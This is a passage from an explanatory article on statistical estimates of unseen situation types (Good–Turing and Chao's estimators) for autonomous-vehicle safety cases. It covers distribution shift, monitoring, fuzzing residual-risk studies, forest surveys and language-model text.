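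Whether real surprises have such a tail is an empirical question, and Koopman puts a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" on the slide. A commenter on *What's hard about long tails*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that having many possible failures doesn't make them likely, and that engineers might still build a better-than-human driver by fixing problems one at a time. The first point is correct, because the risk depends on the total probability of the failures rather than their number. Developers can estimate that probability from the number of failures they have seen exactly once.

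A stronger reply is that one fix may cover many surprises. If each fix in Koopman's second world also prevented 99 similar surprises, there would be only 1,000 groups to find. Driving a billion miles would reveal about 63% of them, and the vehicle would then meet a surprise every 2.7 million miles instead of every 1.01 million. Companies that train one neural network for the whole driving task expect it to generalise this way. Tech Brew (2026) reports the industry view that such systems can handle scenarios they have never seen, and that a system that understands human behaviour needs much less data than one that memorises.

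More recently, Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* argued that a fix may not even prevent the surprise it was meant for. He cites a school district that tried to help train Waymo's robotaxis to stop for school buses, without success. He also notes that many surprises are new combinations of familiar things. A stop sign on a fixed post and one in a construction worker's hand require different behaviour, even if the training data contain plenty of signs, posts and people. The remaining rate of surprises is higher than the missing mass if fixes often fail, and lower if they generalise well. Developers can find out which is the case by counting how often each kind of surprise recurs after the fix.

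Koopman doubts that developers will solve the training problem in the foreseeable future, and notes that robotaxi companies already rely on remote staff to help vehicles in unfamiliar situations. If cars called for help each time they met an unseen type, a fleet of 1,000 with a missing mass of 0.12% would make about seven calls a minute. The cars would also have to recognise that they needed help, which Koopman considers a hard and unsolved problem.

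### Rare types and severe outcomes

"Heavy tail" can also refer to harm, when a few events cause most of the total damage. This differs from a heavy tail of frequencies, and either can occur without the other.

Koopman's essay compares severe crashes to lottery jackpots. The chance of winning the main Powerball prize is one in 292,201,338, so the results of a million tickets will almost certainly not include one. A lottery has only a short list of prizes, so its tail of frequencies isn't heavy. The missing mass after a million tickets is tiny, but the data lack the prize that matters most. Conversely, the slogans painted on delivery vans could have a very heavy tail of frequencies without causing any harm.

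*Driving the Long Tail*, an article by the driver-assistance and self-driving company Mobileye, describes how the two kinds of tail can combine. Training usually minimises the average error, in which each scenario counts only in proportion to its probability, so it does little to reduce errors in rare scenarios. The vehicle may then fail in nearly every variation of a rare scene while its average time between failures still looks acceptable. Mobileye argues that such scenarios are individually improbable but together dominate the safety risk.

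That claim depends on how much harm the scenarios cause as well as how often they occur, so it cannot be tested with frequency counts alone. If the engineer's 0.12% consists of odd-looking vans, a car will meet one every 2.3 hours without consequence. But if a hundredth of that 0.12% consists of situations in which the car fails to see a pedestrian, it will fail this way about once every 230 hours.

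## What happens when the world, or the way of collecting data, changes?

The estimates so far describe the roads as they were when the recording car drove them. The finished vehicle may go into service two years later, in another country, among people who have learned how it behaves. Most of the theory does not cover such changes. Eriksson assumes independent samples from one distribution. Pananjady and colleagues, and Nakul and colleagues, allow neighbouring observations to depend on each other, but still assume the long-run probabilities stay fixed.

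### Two bounds on the unseen probability in service

Let P be the distribution that produced the recordings and Q the distribution the vehicle encounters in service. Type j has probability pⱼ under P and qⱼ under Q. Let U be the set of types missing from the dataset. Its probability under P is the missing mass, P(U), which is about 0.12% for the engineer's 10,000 segments. The engineer needs Q(U), the probability that a segment in service belongs to a type in U.

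One bound uses the total variation distance between P and Q, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set A of types:

TV(P, Q) = max |Q(A) − P(A)| = ½ Σ |qⱼ − pⱼ|

Since U is one of these sets,

Q(U) ≤ P(U) + TV(P, Q)

The other bound uses ratios. If no type is more than c times as likely in service as in the recordings, then qⱼ ≤ c × pⱼ for every type. Adding this up over the unseen types gives

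Q(U) ≤ c × P(U)

If the missing mass is 0.12%, the probability of encountering something unseen in service is at most 1.12% when the distance is one percentage point, and at most 0.36% when c is 3.

The engineer can't calculate the distance or c from the recordings alone, because both depend on Q, and the same 10,000 segments would have been collected whether the vehicle later went to Norway or to Spain. A sample from Q would help, but the engineer could then measure Q(U) directly by counting how many of the new segments fall outside the catalogue. The ratio also has to hold for the unseen types, and the engineer has no recordings of those. A value for c therefore has to come from an argument about what will change, for instance that only the share of driving on each kind of road will differ.

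### A new vehicle and a new mix of roads

Suppose a new kind of delivery vehicle appears after the recording ends and soon occurs in 0.5% of segments, while everything else keeps its relative frequency. The unseen probability rises from 0.12% to 0.995 × 0.12% + 0.5% = 0.62%. A car then meets an unseen type about every 27 minutes instead of every 2.3 hours.

The vehicle had a probability of zero during the recording, so the engineer could not have predicted it from the singletons. If it had been this common then, about 50 segments would have shown it. Its absence is therefore excellent evidence that it was less common during the recording, but provides no information about how common it would become later.

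Now suppose instead that no new types appear, but the mix of roads changes. The dataset contains 9,000 motorway segments with 3 singletons and 1,000 mountain segments with 9, and the two kinds of road share no types. The pooled estimate is 12/10,000, or 0.12%. For a customer who splits the driving equally between them, the estimate is

½ × 3/9,000 + ½ × 9/1,000 = 0.47%

or one unseen type every 36 minutes. This is more than twice the upper end of the engineer's normal interval for the pooled estimate, 0.21%. The pooled interval isn't wrong, but it answers a question about a car that spends 90% of its time on motorways.

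| Change | Unseen probability in service | Bound from the distance | Bound from the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| New vehicle in 0.5% of segments | 0.62% | 0.62% | none |
| Equal split between motorway and mountain | 0.47% | 40.12% | 0.60% |

The distance bound is nearly exact for the new vehicle, while the ratio bound fails because zero multiplied by any finite c is still zero, not 0.5%. For the new mix of roads, the distance is 40 percentage points because driving moves from common motorway types to common mountain types, a shift that hardly involves the unseen types. Mountain types become five times as likely, so c is 5 and the ratio bound is close to the estimate.

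An engineer who expects both changes can combine the bounds by applying the ratio to the types that already existed and adding an allowance of 0.5% for new ones. The combined bound is 1.1%, compared with an estimate of 0.96% for the two changes together. The engineer has to get the allowance from a source other than the recordings.

### Stratifying and reweighting

The calculation for the new mix of roads is a stratified estimate. The engineer estimates the missing mass separately for each part of the data, or stratum, weights each estimate by the share that stratum is expected to have in service, and adds the results. This works if the probabilities within each stratum stay the same and only the shares change.

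Giving each singleton a weight produces the same answer. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) describes the general technique, which multiplies each observation's contribution by the ratio of its probability in use to its probability in the data. It applies to leave-one-out cross-validation as well as to training, and the Good–Turing estimate is a leave-one-out estimate. With weights wⱼ = qⱼ/pⱼ, the average of the weighted estimate is

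Σ wⱼpⱼ(1 − pⱼ)^(n−1) = Σ qⱼ(1 − pⱼ)^(n−1)

which is the expected unseen probability under Q for a dataset one segment smaller. A motorway singleton gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or 0.56, and a mountain singleton gets 5. The sum covers only types with pⱼ above zero, so no choice of weights can account for the new delivery vehicle.

Large weights also magnify random error. If four of the five types seen twice are mountain types, the standard error for the equal split is 0.21 percentage points and the 95% interval runs from 0.06% to 0.87%. Almost all of this uncertainty comes from the 1,000 mountain segments, so the next recordings should come from the mountains. The survey mentions raising weights to a power between 0 and 1 to stabilise them in training. A power of one half would lower the estimate from 0.47% to 0.22%. A model may learn better from such weights, but here they would understate what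 the customer will meet.

Real strata usually share types. A type that appears once in the mountains may also appear in hundreds of motorway recordings, in which case the dataset doesn't lack it. The engineer should therefore count only the mountain segments whose type occurs nowhere else in the dataset. *Estimating the unseen from multiple populations* (2017) goes further by estimating how frequencies in several populations are related, and shows that this can lead to many more discoveries for the same sampling budget.

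*Bayesian discovery of species in multiple areas* (2025) points out that the chance that the next observation is new may be too small to be useful for planning. Its method instead calculates the chance of finding something new with any amount of further sampling in each of two areas, and distinguishes species new to one area from those new to both. The engineer can do a simple version of this with the existing estimates. The next mountain segment has a 0.9% chance of being of an unseen type, but 100 mountain segments, or 17 minutes of driving, have a 60% chance of including at least one. For 100 motorway segments, the chance is 3%.

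All of this requires the engineer to know how common each kind of case will be when the model is in use. In *Learning Unknown Examples For ML Model Generalization*, Chung, Haas and colleagues (2018) tried to correct a biased dataset without any data from that setting. They distinguish "benign" unknowns, which are missing by chance, from "malignant" ones, which are missing because the data come from a different distribution. Collecting more data from the same source reduces only the benign unknowns.

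Their method needs several overlapping sources. Suppose a dataset of companies combines business directories. Large companies appear in most of them, but many small ones appear in only one. The researchers group the companies by size, use a species estimator to calculate how many are missing from each group, and give more weight to groups with many missing members. In their experiments, the correction often improved predictions on new data, and tended to do little harm when the original data were already representative.

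The method can't account for a company that no directory would ever list. It also works only if the quantity being estimated counts every company once. Knowing how many mountain types are missing would not tell the driving engineer how often customers will visit the mountains.

### When a single accident rate hides the conditions

A single accident rate has the same problem as the pooled 0.12%. Developers who use test mileage to argue that an autonomous vehicle is safe often estimate one probability of an accident per mile. Popov (2025), in *Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic*, objects that this treats an easy motorway mile the same as a difficult one, so a developer could build up reassuring mileage in easy conditions.

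Popov illustrates the effect with five invented operating conditions. In the most dangerous one, the expected probability of an accident is 0.66% per mile, five times as high as in the safest. Moving 30% of the driving from the safest condition to the most dangerous raises the overall probability from 0.23% to 0.39%, although the vehicle has not changed. A single rate based on the old mix of conditions would be too low for the new one.

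A second example uses Bayesian inference, which updates a prior belief with data. Before a test, an assessor is 41% confident that the accident probability is below 0.2% per mile. Five cars then drive 500 miles without an accident. A model with a single accident rate raises the assessor's confidence to 56%. Conservative Bayesian inference, which uses the least favourable prior consistent with a few stated beliefs, raises it to 54%. Popov's model, which has a separate rate for each condition, lowers it to 36%.

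Confidence falls after an accident-free test because the model also updates the share of driving expected in each condition. The assessor expected 10% of driving to be in the most dangerous condition, but the test cars spent a quarter of their miles there, which raises the expected share to 23%. With Popov's numbers, the expected accident probability rises from 0.229% to 0.245% per mile. It would fall to 0.195% if the assessor kept the original shares and updated only the five accident rates.

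The pessimistic result is therefore right only if the test miles represent where customers will drive. A developer would be penalised for deliberately testing cars in difficult conditions. Popov's broader criticism doesn't depend on this step, and he warns that the mix of conditions in testing may differ greatly from the mix after deployment. An assessor who keeps the conditions separate can recalculate the overall rate for a new mix and test further only where there is little evidence. Popov accepts that the average mix may be stable for a large, established fleet, but thinks this is unlikely early in deployment.

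His examples are invented, and they assume that experience in one condition gives no information about the others. But a single fault could cause accidents in several conditions, which would make the five rates related. The model also has a fixed list of conditions, so it cannot represent an unlisted one.

### Changes that recordings can and cannot anticipate

Stratifying helps with some kinds of change but not others. Seasons recur, so an engineer with recordings from every season can weight each one by its share of the year. If there are no winter recordings, the winter stratum has zero singletons among zero segments, and the engineer can't calculate an estimate for it.

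A new region may differ from the old ones mainly in how often familiar conditions occur, for example because it has more mountain roads or more rain. Reweighting can correct for that, but not for road signs or vehicles found only in the new region, so the engineer needs some recordings from there. If 1,000 independent segments from the region contain nothing outside the catalogue, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.3% for the region's unseen probability.

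Gradual drift, such as a slow increase in the number of electric scooters, makes old recordings less representative each year. The engineer can treat the most recent period as a stratum and count the recent segments whose type occurs nowhere else in the dataset. If eight of the twelve singletons come from the latest 2,500 segments, the estimate for current conditions is 8/2,500, or 0.32%, instead of 0.12%. A shorter period is more up to date but contains fewer singletons. If the engineer can justify a maximum speed of drift, the distance bound can be used to set an expiry date. For example, if the missing mass starts at 0.12% and the distance grows by at most 0.05 percentage points a month, the unseen probability after a year is at most 0.72%.

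Reweighting earlier recordings doesn't help with inventions such as the new delivery vehicle, because they don't appear in those recordings. The engineer may hear about an invention from its manufacturer, but otherwise has to notice it on the road.

The automated vehicles can change what they encounter. If pedestrians learn that these cars always stop, more people may step into the road without looking. A human-driven recording car would not provoke this behaviour, and a hundred automated cars in a large city might not either. The effect might not appear until there are 10,000. A gradual release gives the developer a chance to measure it, but each increase in fleet size may change Q again.

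### Monitoring the rate of new types

Monitoring can detect all of these changes once they affect enough driving. The engineer freezes the catalogue when the vehicle goes into service and counts how many later segments fall outside it. With a missing mass of 0.12%, about six of every 5,000 segments should fall outside the catalogue, rising to about 31 after the new delivery vehicle appears.

The engineer counts segments rather than newly discovered types. This matters because the delivery vehicle adds only one type to the list, however often it appears. The earlier forecast was about 5 new types in 5,000 further segments, with an interval from zero to 11, so one more would go unnoticed.

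An alarm can detect a change within a few hours of driving. Suppose it goes off when at least five segments in a batch of 1,000 fall outside the catalogue. If nothing has changed and the true missing mass is 0.12%, fewer than 1% of batches set it off. With the delivery vehicle on the roads, about 74% do. The low false alarm rate depends on the original estimate being right. If the missing mass had been 0.21% all along, the rate would be about 6%. False alarms would also be more frequent if a car followed the same unfamiliar vehicle for a minute and that vehicle was counted six times.

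Rarer new types take longer to find. A new type with a probability of one in a million per segment would not trigger an alarm based on 1,000 segments, though a fleet that drives a million segments a day would meet it about once a day. A person or a program also has to recognise that it is new, which a learned catalogue cannot do if it assigns everything to its nearest entry. Monitoring detects a new condition only after a vehicle has had to handle it.

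### Recordings that go looking for novelty

Even if the world stays the same, the data may not represent it, because engineers often collect unusual situations on purpose. A recorder may save only moments that the driving software failed to predict. In active learning, a model selects the examples it is likely to learn most from. Both can be sensible ways to build a training set, but they make the singletons misleading.

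Selective data collection can make the Good–Turing estimate too high or too low. If a recorder saves a segment only when its type is not yet in the dataset, every type appears exactly once, and the estimate is 100% however complete the catalogue is. If the engineer instead uses the fleet to collect two more examples of each of the 12 singletons, no singletons remain and the estimate falls to zero. But that search covered only known types, so the missing mass may still be 0.12%.

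Researchers have studied this problem most closely in software fuzzing, which runs a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to find errors. *STADS* (2018) applied species estimators to fuzzing by treating program behaviours, such as reaching a certain piece of code, as species. The chance that the next input reveals a new behaviour (the discovery probability) is an upper limit on the chance that it reveals a new error (the residual risk).

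Liyanage (2021) explains in *Security Guarantees for Automated Software Testing* that a blackbox fuzzer makes random changes to a fixed collection of starting inputs, called seeds. Its inputs therefore always come from the same distribution. A greybox fuzzer adds any input that reaches new code to the collection, then makes random changes to that input too. Each find changes the distribution of later inputs and tends to make further finds more likely.

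Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, call the resulting error adaptive bias. They found that estimators designed for blackbox fuzzing substantially underestimate the risk in greybox fuzzing. A tester who stops when the estimated risk reaches the permitted level might need to run the fuzzer for orders of magnitude longer before the actual risk reaches it.

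As a simplified example, suppose a fuzzer has tried 100,000 inputs, the last 1,000 of them after a new seed opened up an unexplored part of the program. Five of those 1,000 inputs each reached a different piece of code that no other input has reached, and there are no other singletons. The pooled estimate is 5/100,000, or 0.005%, while the estimate from the last 1,000 inputs alone is 0.5%. The pooled estimate is lower because its denominator includes the first 99,000 inputs, which had little chance of reaching this code.

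Böhme and colleagues proposed two kinds of correction. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) later tested them on eight programs. The "Reset" estimator counts singletons only among inputs generated since a recent seed was added. "Mean Local" makes a separate estimate for each seed and weights it by the probability that the fuzzer will choose that seed next.

Reset's estimates were too low for every program, by a factor of about 2,600 on average. Lee and Böhme's formula for it divides the number of recent singletons by the number of inputs in the whole campaign, which may explain part of the error. Mean Local's estimates were too high by a factor of about 70 on average, partly because it assigns any seed the fuzzer hasn't yet tried, and so has no data on, at least a 50% chance of leading to something new. When Lee and Böhme adjusted it to count pieces of code that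 always appear together as one discovery, the average factor fell to about 33.

An estimate that is too high wastes computing time, but one that is too low can lead a tester to release unsafe software. Mean Local is therefore the safer choice, though neither correction gives an accurate probability.

To forecast the discovery rate in a fuzzing campaign, Liyanage, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing*, cut the campaign into overlapping stretches and shuffled the inputs within each, so that each stretch resembled a sample from one average distribution. They estimated the discovery rate for each stretch and extended the trend into the future, having observed that it is roughly a straight line on logarithmic scales. For four of five programs, the error was at most a tenth of that of a standard ecological forecast. Longer stretches provide more data but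 also contain more change. Driving data might not follow such a line, and a sudden invention would disrupt the trend.

Another proposal is to wait until feedback makes little difference. Liyanage reports that adaptive bias declines as a campaign continues, and some researchers have suggested that it is minimal when the number of types seen exactly once equals the number seen exactly twice. *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing* (Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan to test this by comparing fuzzers with and without feedback and by using artificial programs in which the amount of reachable code is known.

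The suggestion rests on a proof for equally likely types. In that case, once the number of singletons (f1) equals the number of types seen twice (f2), the number of unseen types never again exceeds f1. But with a power-law tail, f2 is expected to stay below half of f1 in a large sample, so we wouldn't expect the two to become equal. The engineer's dataset has 12 singletons and 5 types seen twice, so it hasn't reached that point.

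Even an accurate estimate describes only the process that produced the data. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) limits its proposed security guarantee to attackers whose resources and fuzzer are no better than the tester's. An attacker with a better fuzzer draws inputs from a different distribution, which may concentrate on the behaviours the tester missed.

An engineer with a driving fleet can use triggers and active learning to build the catalogue, then freeze it and check it against a fresh random sample of ordinary driving. A greybox fuzzer lacks this option, which works for a fleet because the roads don't change when the recorder becomes more selective. If three of 5,000 independent segments in that sample are of types not in the catalogue, the missing mass is below 0.16% with 95% confidence, however the engineer built the catalogue.

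If a fresh sample is too expensive, the engineer can weight the existing data, as long as the recorder saves segments with fixed, known probabilities. Suppose a car drives 100,000 segments, and the recorder saves every segment in rain and a random 1% of the others. Each singleton in rain then counts once, and each other singleton counts 100 times. With ten rainy singletons and two dry ones, the estimate is 210/100,000, or 0.21%. The two dry singletons contribute 200 of the 210, so the estimate is very imprecise. This correction does not work if the recorder's trigger changes after each find, because the probabilities are then not fixed.

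## How well have the estimates done where the unseen could be checked?

An engineer who estimates the missing mass at 0.12% can't look up the right answer, but researchers can test the same formulas by applying them to a fully counted population or by waiting for more data.

The easiest test is to hide part of a dataset and forecast it from the rest, using a random split like those described earlier. Both parts then come from the same roads in the same year, so the test can't show how accurate an estimate would be if the world changed. It also can't check an estimate of the total number of types, because some may be missing from both parts.

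Researchers can check an estimated total in a simulation, because they know every type in the population they sample from. But that population may be simpler than a real one. Many of the simulations in earlier sections made all types equally likely or set their probabilities with a simple formula.

The most demanding test is to write down a forecast, collect more data and compare the two. Later data can show that an estimate of the total was too low, but not that it was too high, since the missing types might still appear.

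### Software testing as species discovery

Fuzzing suits this last test well, because a fuzzer can try more than a thousand inputs a second for weeks. Testers also need the answer in practice. *Assurance in Software Testing* (Böhme, 2018) describes a company whose fuzzer helps to certify medical devices. The certification scheme doesn't specify how much fuzzing is enough, and the company's researchers decide mostly from experience.

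An older objection holds that nobody can do better. Engineers can test a bridge at a few critical points because its behaviour is continuous, but a program can behave very differently on two nearly identical inputs. A programmer can also easily write a branch that random inputs will practically never reach. Böhme replies that the species estimators don't assume continuity and that typical programs don't resemble such counterexamples, though the claim about typical programs is an empirical question.

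In the *STADS* experiments, Böhme defined a species as the path an input takes through the program, together with whether the program crashes. Each input takes exactly one path, so the paths partition the inputs, although the fuzzer groups similar paths together. He estimated the discovery probability with the Good–Turing formula.

A week-long campaign on libjpeg-turbo, a library for reading images, shows why a tester might want this estimate. Between hours 12 and 24, the Good–Turing estimate of the discovery probability fell ninefold. A tester who looked only at the time since the last new path was found might have thought that discoveries were speeding up, because that time was 18 minutes at hour 12 and 31 seconds at hour 24. The time since the last discovery is very noisy, and in this campaign estimates based on it could change by a factor of 10,000 within seconds.

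We can also check forecasts against the same campaign. The table takes the published counts and applies the formula Böhme used for forecasting, which assumes that the number of paths levels off at Chao's bound.

| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs tried | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| Paths found | 4,944 | about 5,090 |
| Paths seen once | 447 | 95 |
| Paths seen twice | 70 | 42 |
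| Undiscovered paths by Chao's formula | 1,427 | 107 |
| Forecast of new paths | 371 in the next 12 hours | 107 in the next six days |
| New paths actually found | about 150 | about 300 |

The forecast of new paths at 12 hours was about two and a half times too high, and the one at 24 hours was nearly three times too low. Each was off by only about 4% of the total number of paths, so a forecast can be close on the total and still be badly wrong about what is new.

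The main experiment in *STADS* measures errors as a share of the total. Böhme tested six open-source programs, including an encryption library, a video library and a network analyser, and ran ten 100-hour campaigns on each. He forecast the number of paths 30 minutes to four hours ahead. In the first 12 hours, the average errors ranged from 20% too low to 50% too high. From hour 18 onwards, the forecasts were within 2% on average.

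The 2% error is less impressive than it sounds because discoveries had slowed. Between hours 48 and 100, the XML reader libxml2 was still finding the most new paths of any program, but its total grew by only about 1% every four hours. By then, a forecast of no new paths would also have been within 2%.

The benchmark for the estimated total number of paths was the same formula's estimate at 100 hours, so the error had to disappear by then. The estimates came within 10% of this benchmark after 12 hours for four programs and after 48 hours for the other two. When Böhme let the libxml2 campaigns run for 800 hours, they found 10,846 paths on average, more than the total of about 9,900 that the average figures at 48 hours imply.

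Böhme checked estimates of the discovery probability mainly by comparing campaigns. Ten campaigns on the same program gave estimates within a factor of ten of each other, while estimates for different programs differed by a factor of 1,000 or more. This shows that the estimate is repeatable, but all ten estimates could be wrong in the same direction, as they may be when a fuzzer's discoveries guide its later inputs.

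### False peaks

*Reachable Coverage* (Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues, 2023) put seven estimators of the total to a harder test, counting basic blocks (stretches of code without branches). On five small programs, the fuzzer reached every block it could within a million inputs, so the right answer was known. After underestimating at first, six of the seven estimators were on average at most 15% too high, and the two jackknife estimators did best.

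They then ran 30 one-week campaigns on each of six larger programs. The table compares the average estimates after one day with what the fuzzer had found by the end of the week.

| Program | Blocks found in one day | Highest of the seven estimates | Blocks found in one week |
|---|---|---|---|
| ffmpeg | 15,296 | 17,237 | 22,555 |
| freetype2 | 6,294 | 7,068 | 7,204 |
| gif2png | 486 | 486 | 506 |
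| jasper | 3,959 | 4,517 | 4,584 |
| jsoncpp | 1,113 | 1,113 | 1,124 |
| readelf | 2,716 | 3,105 | 3,056 |

In five of the six programs, the fuzzer found more blocks in a week than any estimator had predicted it would ever find. Liyanage and colleagues call these estimates "false peaks", after the places mountaineers mistake for the summit. For gif2png and jsoncpp, all seven estimates after one day implied that nothing was left to find. Chao's formula gives a lower bound, so a higher total doesn't contradict it, but a tester who treated the bound as the total would have stopped too early.

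Guided fuzzing can't fully explain the unreliable estimates. In a third experiment, the researchers treated the frequencies recorded during a week as the true probabilities and drew independent samples from them. The estimates were still unreliable until the sample reached about a tenth of the size needed to find everything, and then came within 3%. Real programs are likely to be harder, because the simulation left out anything too rare to appear in that week.

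Reaching that stage may take a very long time. The researchers also examined week-long campaigns on 32 programs from a public benchmark and saw the number of branches level off in only one. In most of the others, each tenfold increase in running time added roughly the same number of new branches.

The discovery rate can be forecast without knowing the total. *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing* (Liyanage and colleagues), whose method of shuffling stretches of a campaign was described earlier, also predicted when the rate would fall to a chosen target. Around the predicted time, the actual rate missed the target by a median of 37% to 143%, depending on the program, compared with 88% to 154% for the standard ecological forecast. The newer method is better on most programs, but a tester who used it to plan a stopping date could still find the rate at twice the target.

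### Forests where every tree is known

Ecologists face the same problem when they survey plants in scattered plots. Di Biase, Fattorini and Marcelli (2025), in *A design-based view of species richness estimation in environmental surveys*, simulated such surveys in two forests for which they had complete data. One, in Panama, has 221,758 trees of 302 species on 50 hectares. The other, in Massachusetts, has 77,536 trees of 55 species on 35 hectares. They placed 10, 20 or 50 circular plots at random, each with a radius of 10 metres, and repeated every survey 10,000 times. They then applied eight estimators from SPADE, a software package that ecologists use widely. The results for Panama include:

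| Plots | Species missing from the survey | Shortfall of Chao's estimate | Shortfall of the second-order jackknife | Chao's 95% intervals that contained the true number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 54% | 39% | 32% | 2% |
| 20 | 43% | 30% | 23% | 7% |
| 50 | 31% | 21% | 14% | 16% |

The researchers call this negative bias "massive". With 50 plots, about 3% of the Panama forest, Chao's formula accounted for only about a third of the missing species. With 50 plots in Massachusetts, the eight estimators' results were still 14% to 25% too low.

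The main cause is the large number of species with very few trees. Chao's formula comes close to the total only when the rare species are about equally easy to find, and here they were not. The intervals were also too narrow, because the software assumes that species turn up in a plot independently, but species tend to share habitats or avoid each other.

Di Biase and colleagues reduced the bias by adding a list of rare species, like those botanists compile by searching for them. In the simulations, a perfect list of the 30% of species hardest to find brought the average error within 8%. A real list would be less complete, but it can still show that an estimate is too low. In the Maremma Regional Park in Tuscany, 90 plots contained 608 plant species, and a botanists' list raised the number of known species to 962. All the standard estimates from the plots were below 962.

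The driving engineer can run the same check. Chao's bound for the 10,000 segments is 14.4 unseen types. If police reports and experienced drivers supply 40 real types that the recordings lack, the engineer knows without more driving that the number of unseen types is far above 14.4.

*Comparison of species richness estimators* gives a similar warning from biology. It takes random subsamples of data on the virus HTLV-1, on microbes and on T-cell receptors, the molecules that immune cells use to recognise infections. Five common estimators gave consistent results across sample sizes where the species accumulation curve had levelled off, but elsewhere their estimates kept rising as the sample grew. The true total was fixed, so at least the smaller estimates were wrong. A sixth method, DivE, accurately predicted the number of species in the full datasets from subsamples, but this doesn't establish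 how many species the full datasets had missed.

### New continuations in text

Machine-learning researchers can test estimates of the missing mass itself, because they have large amounts of text to hold back. In *Forking*, Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied language models that train on the same text several times. The researchers wanted to know how often a familiar phrase continues in a way that never appeared in the training text. Here a context is two or three successive tokens (words or pieces of words), and each possible next token is a type.

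Their estimate extends Good–Turing to many contexts at once. To estimate how often a context seen once in the training text will continue in a new way, the researchers use contexts seen twice. If they hide one of the two occurrences, its continuation is new if it differs from the other's. The estimate is the share of hidden occurrences with new continuations. Contexts seen three times provide the estimate for those seen twice, and so on.

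Yu and colleagues counted contexts in 49.7 million tokens of training text, estimated what share of their continuations would be new, and checked the estimates on 49.1 million positions in separate text from the same collection. For two-token contexts seen once, the estimate was 69.9% and the measured share was 79.0%. For three-token contexts seen once, the figures were 66.9% and 78.0%. Across all groups of contexts seen from one to 1,000 times, the estimate was between 86% and 94% of the measured share, so it was always too low but closely followed the decline in new continuations as contexts were seen more often.

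The researchers found a similar shortfall when they split the training text itself in two, so differences between the two texts can't be the only cause. They point out that natural text also violates the independence assumption. A document about one subject repeats its own phrases, which makes them look more familiar than they will be in the next document. The driving engineer gets the same kind of underestimate by holding out single segments instead of whole drives.

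*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) uses the same count to prove a lower bound on how often certain language models state falsehoods. Under certain assumptions, a calibrated model (one whose probabilities match how often pieces of information occur in language) must state falsehoods about arbitrary facts at a rate close to or above the share of such facts that appear exactly once in its training data. This is a theorem about an idealised model before any later training to reduce errors, so it doesn't test whether the estimate of the missing mass is accurate.

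### What a test on driving data would need

Of these estimates, the one for the probability that the next observation is new has the best record. On text, it was 6% to 14% too low for a fresh sample about as large as the original. Forecasts of how many types a larger sample will contain have worked when the sample grew only a little, such as by four more hours after 18 hours of fuzzing, but they are less informative about how many new types will appear. Estimates of the total number of types have been reliable only when little was left to find.

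No comparable test seems to have been published for driving or sensor data, but a company with a fleet could run one. At the end of this year, it would freeze its partition and sorting software. It would then use this year's recordings to forecast the share of next year's segments that will fall outside the catalogue and the number of new types that a given amount of driving will reveal. It would record both forecasts, with intervals, before the new data arrive. A year later, it would count the new types in a random sample of ordinary driving.

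The later sample has to be large. If the true share is 0.12%, about 12 of 10,000 independent segments would be of unseen types, but chance alone could produce anything from 6 to 19. With 100,000 segments, the company would expect 120, give or take 21, and could measure the share to within about a fifth.

A single forecast can also succeed by luck. The company could make separate forecasts for 20 cities and count how many of the 95% intervals contain the result. If the intervals contained the result only 80% of the time, at least 19 of the 20 would still succeed in about 7% of such tests. This calculation assumes that the cities are independent, but a new kind of delivery vehicle might appear in all of them at once. The company should also score two simpler forecasts, one that nothing new will appear and one that this year's discovery rate will continue, to see whether the statistical estimate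 is more accurate.

To find out why a forecast failed, the company can repeat the test within this year's data, first on randomly chosen segments and then on whole drives. If the forecast works on segments but not on drives, that would suggest that neighbouring recordings are not independent. If it works on both but fails the following year, the roads or the fleet have probably changed.

People would have to check the sorting by hand, including a random sample of the segments the software assigned to known types. Otherwise, if the software's learned catalogue had no room for new types, a forecast of zero new types would appear exactly right.

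## What could such a number prove in a safety case?

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless vehicles, which relies on such arguments, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers must also have audited safety management systems covering a vehicle's full life cycle (UN News, 2026). The drafts relied more on the safety case and on monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail tests, according to a record of the March 2026 negotiations published by GlobalAutoRegs. An engineer who has estimated a missing mass of 0.12% therefore has to work out which part of the argument the estimate supports.

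### Dividing the risk between seen and unseen types

Let M be the missing mass, h_U the average probability of harm in a segment of an unseen type, and h_S the same for a recorded type. The probability of harm in a random segment is then

h = M × h_U + (1 − M) × h_S

The recordings provide an estimate of M, but not of h_U. Suppose the safety case allows unseen types to cause a severe injury at most once in ten million hours. This target is illustrative, but it is close to one in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025), which describes how BMW developed its first Level 3 system. In the paper's invented example, human drivers cause 1.5 severe or fatal injuries per ten million hours, and the automated system has to do better.

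A car drives 360 ten-second segments an hour, so a missing mass of 0.12% means 0.43 encounters with unseen types per hour. To meet the target, the chance of harm per encounter must be below

0.0000001 / 0.43 = 0.00000023

or about 2.3 in ten million. The requirement becomes stricter if the engineer uses one of the higher figures from earlier sections:

| Missing mass | Encounters per hour | Permitted harm per ten million encounters |
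|---|---|---|
| 0.12% (estimate) | 0.43 | 2.3 |
| 0.21% (top of the normal interval) | 0.76 | 1.3 |
| 0.34% (limit from the random split) | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| 1.5% (estimate for a new city) | 5.4 | 0.2 |

An unseen type may be harmless, such as a van with an unfamiliar slogan, and even a misjudgement often has no consequences. Popov, Buerkle and colleagues (2022), in *Modelling road hazards and the effect on AV safety of hazardous failures*, treat an accident as a system failure that coincides with a hazard on the road. They found that a car's perception system can be allowed to fail more often than the car is allowed to crash, because many failures happen when there is no hazard. If a car generalised so well that h_U equalled h_S, the missing mass would drop out of the equation.

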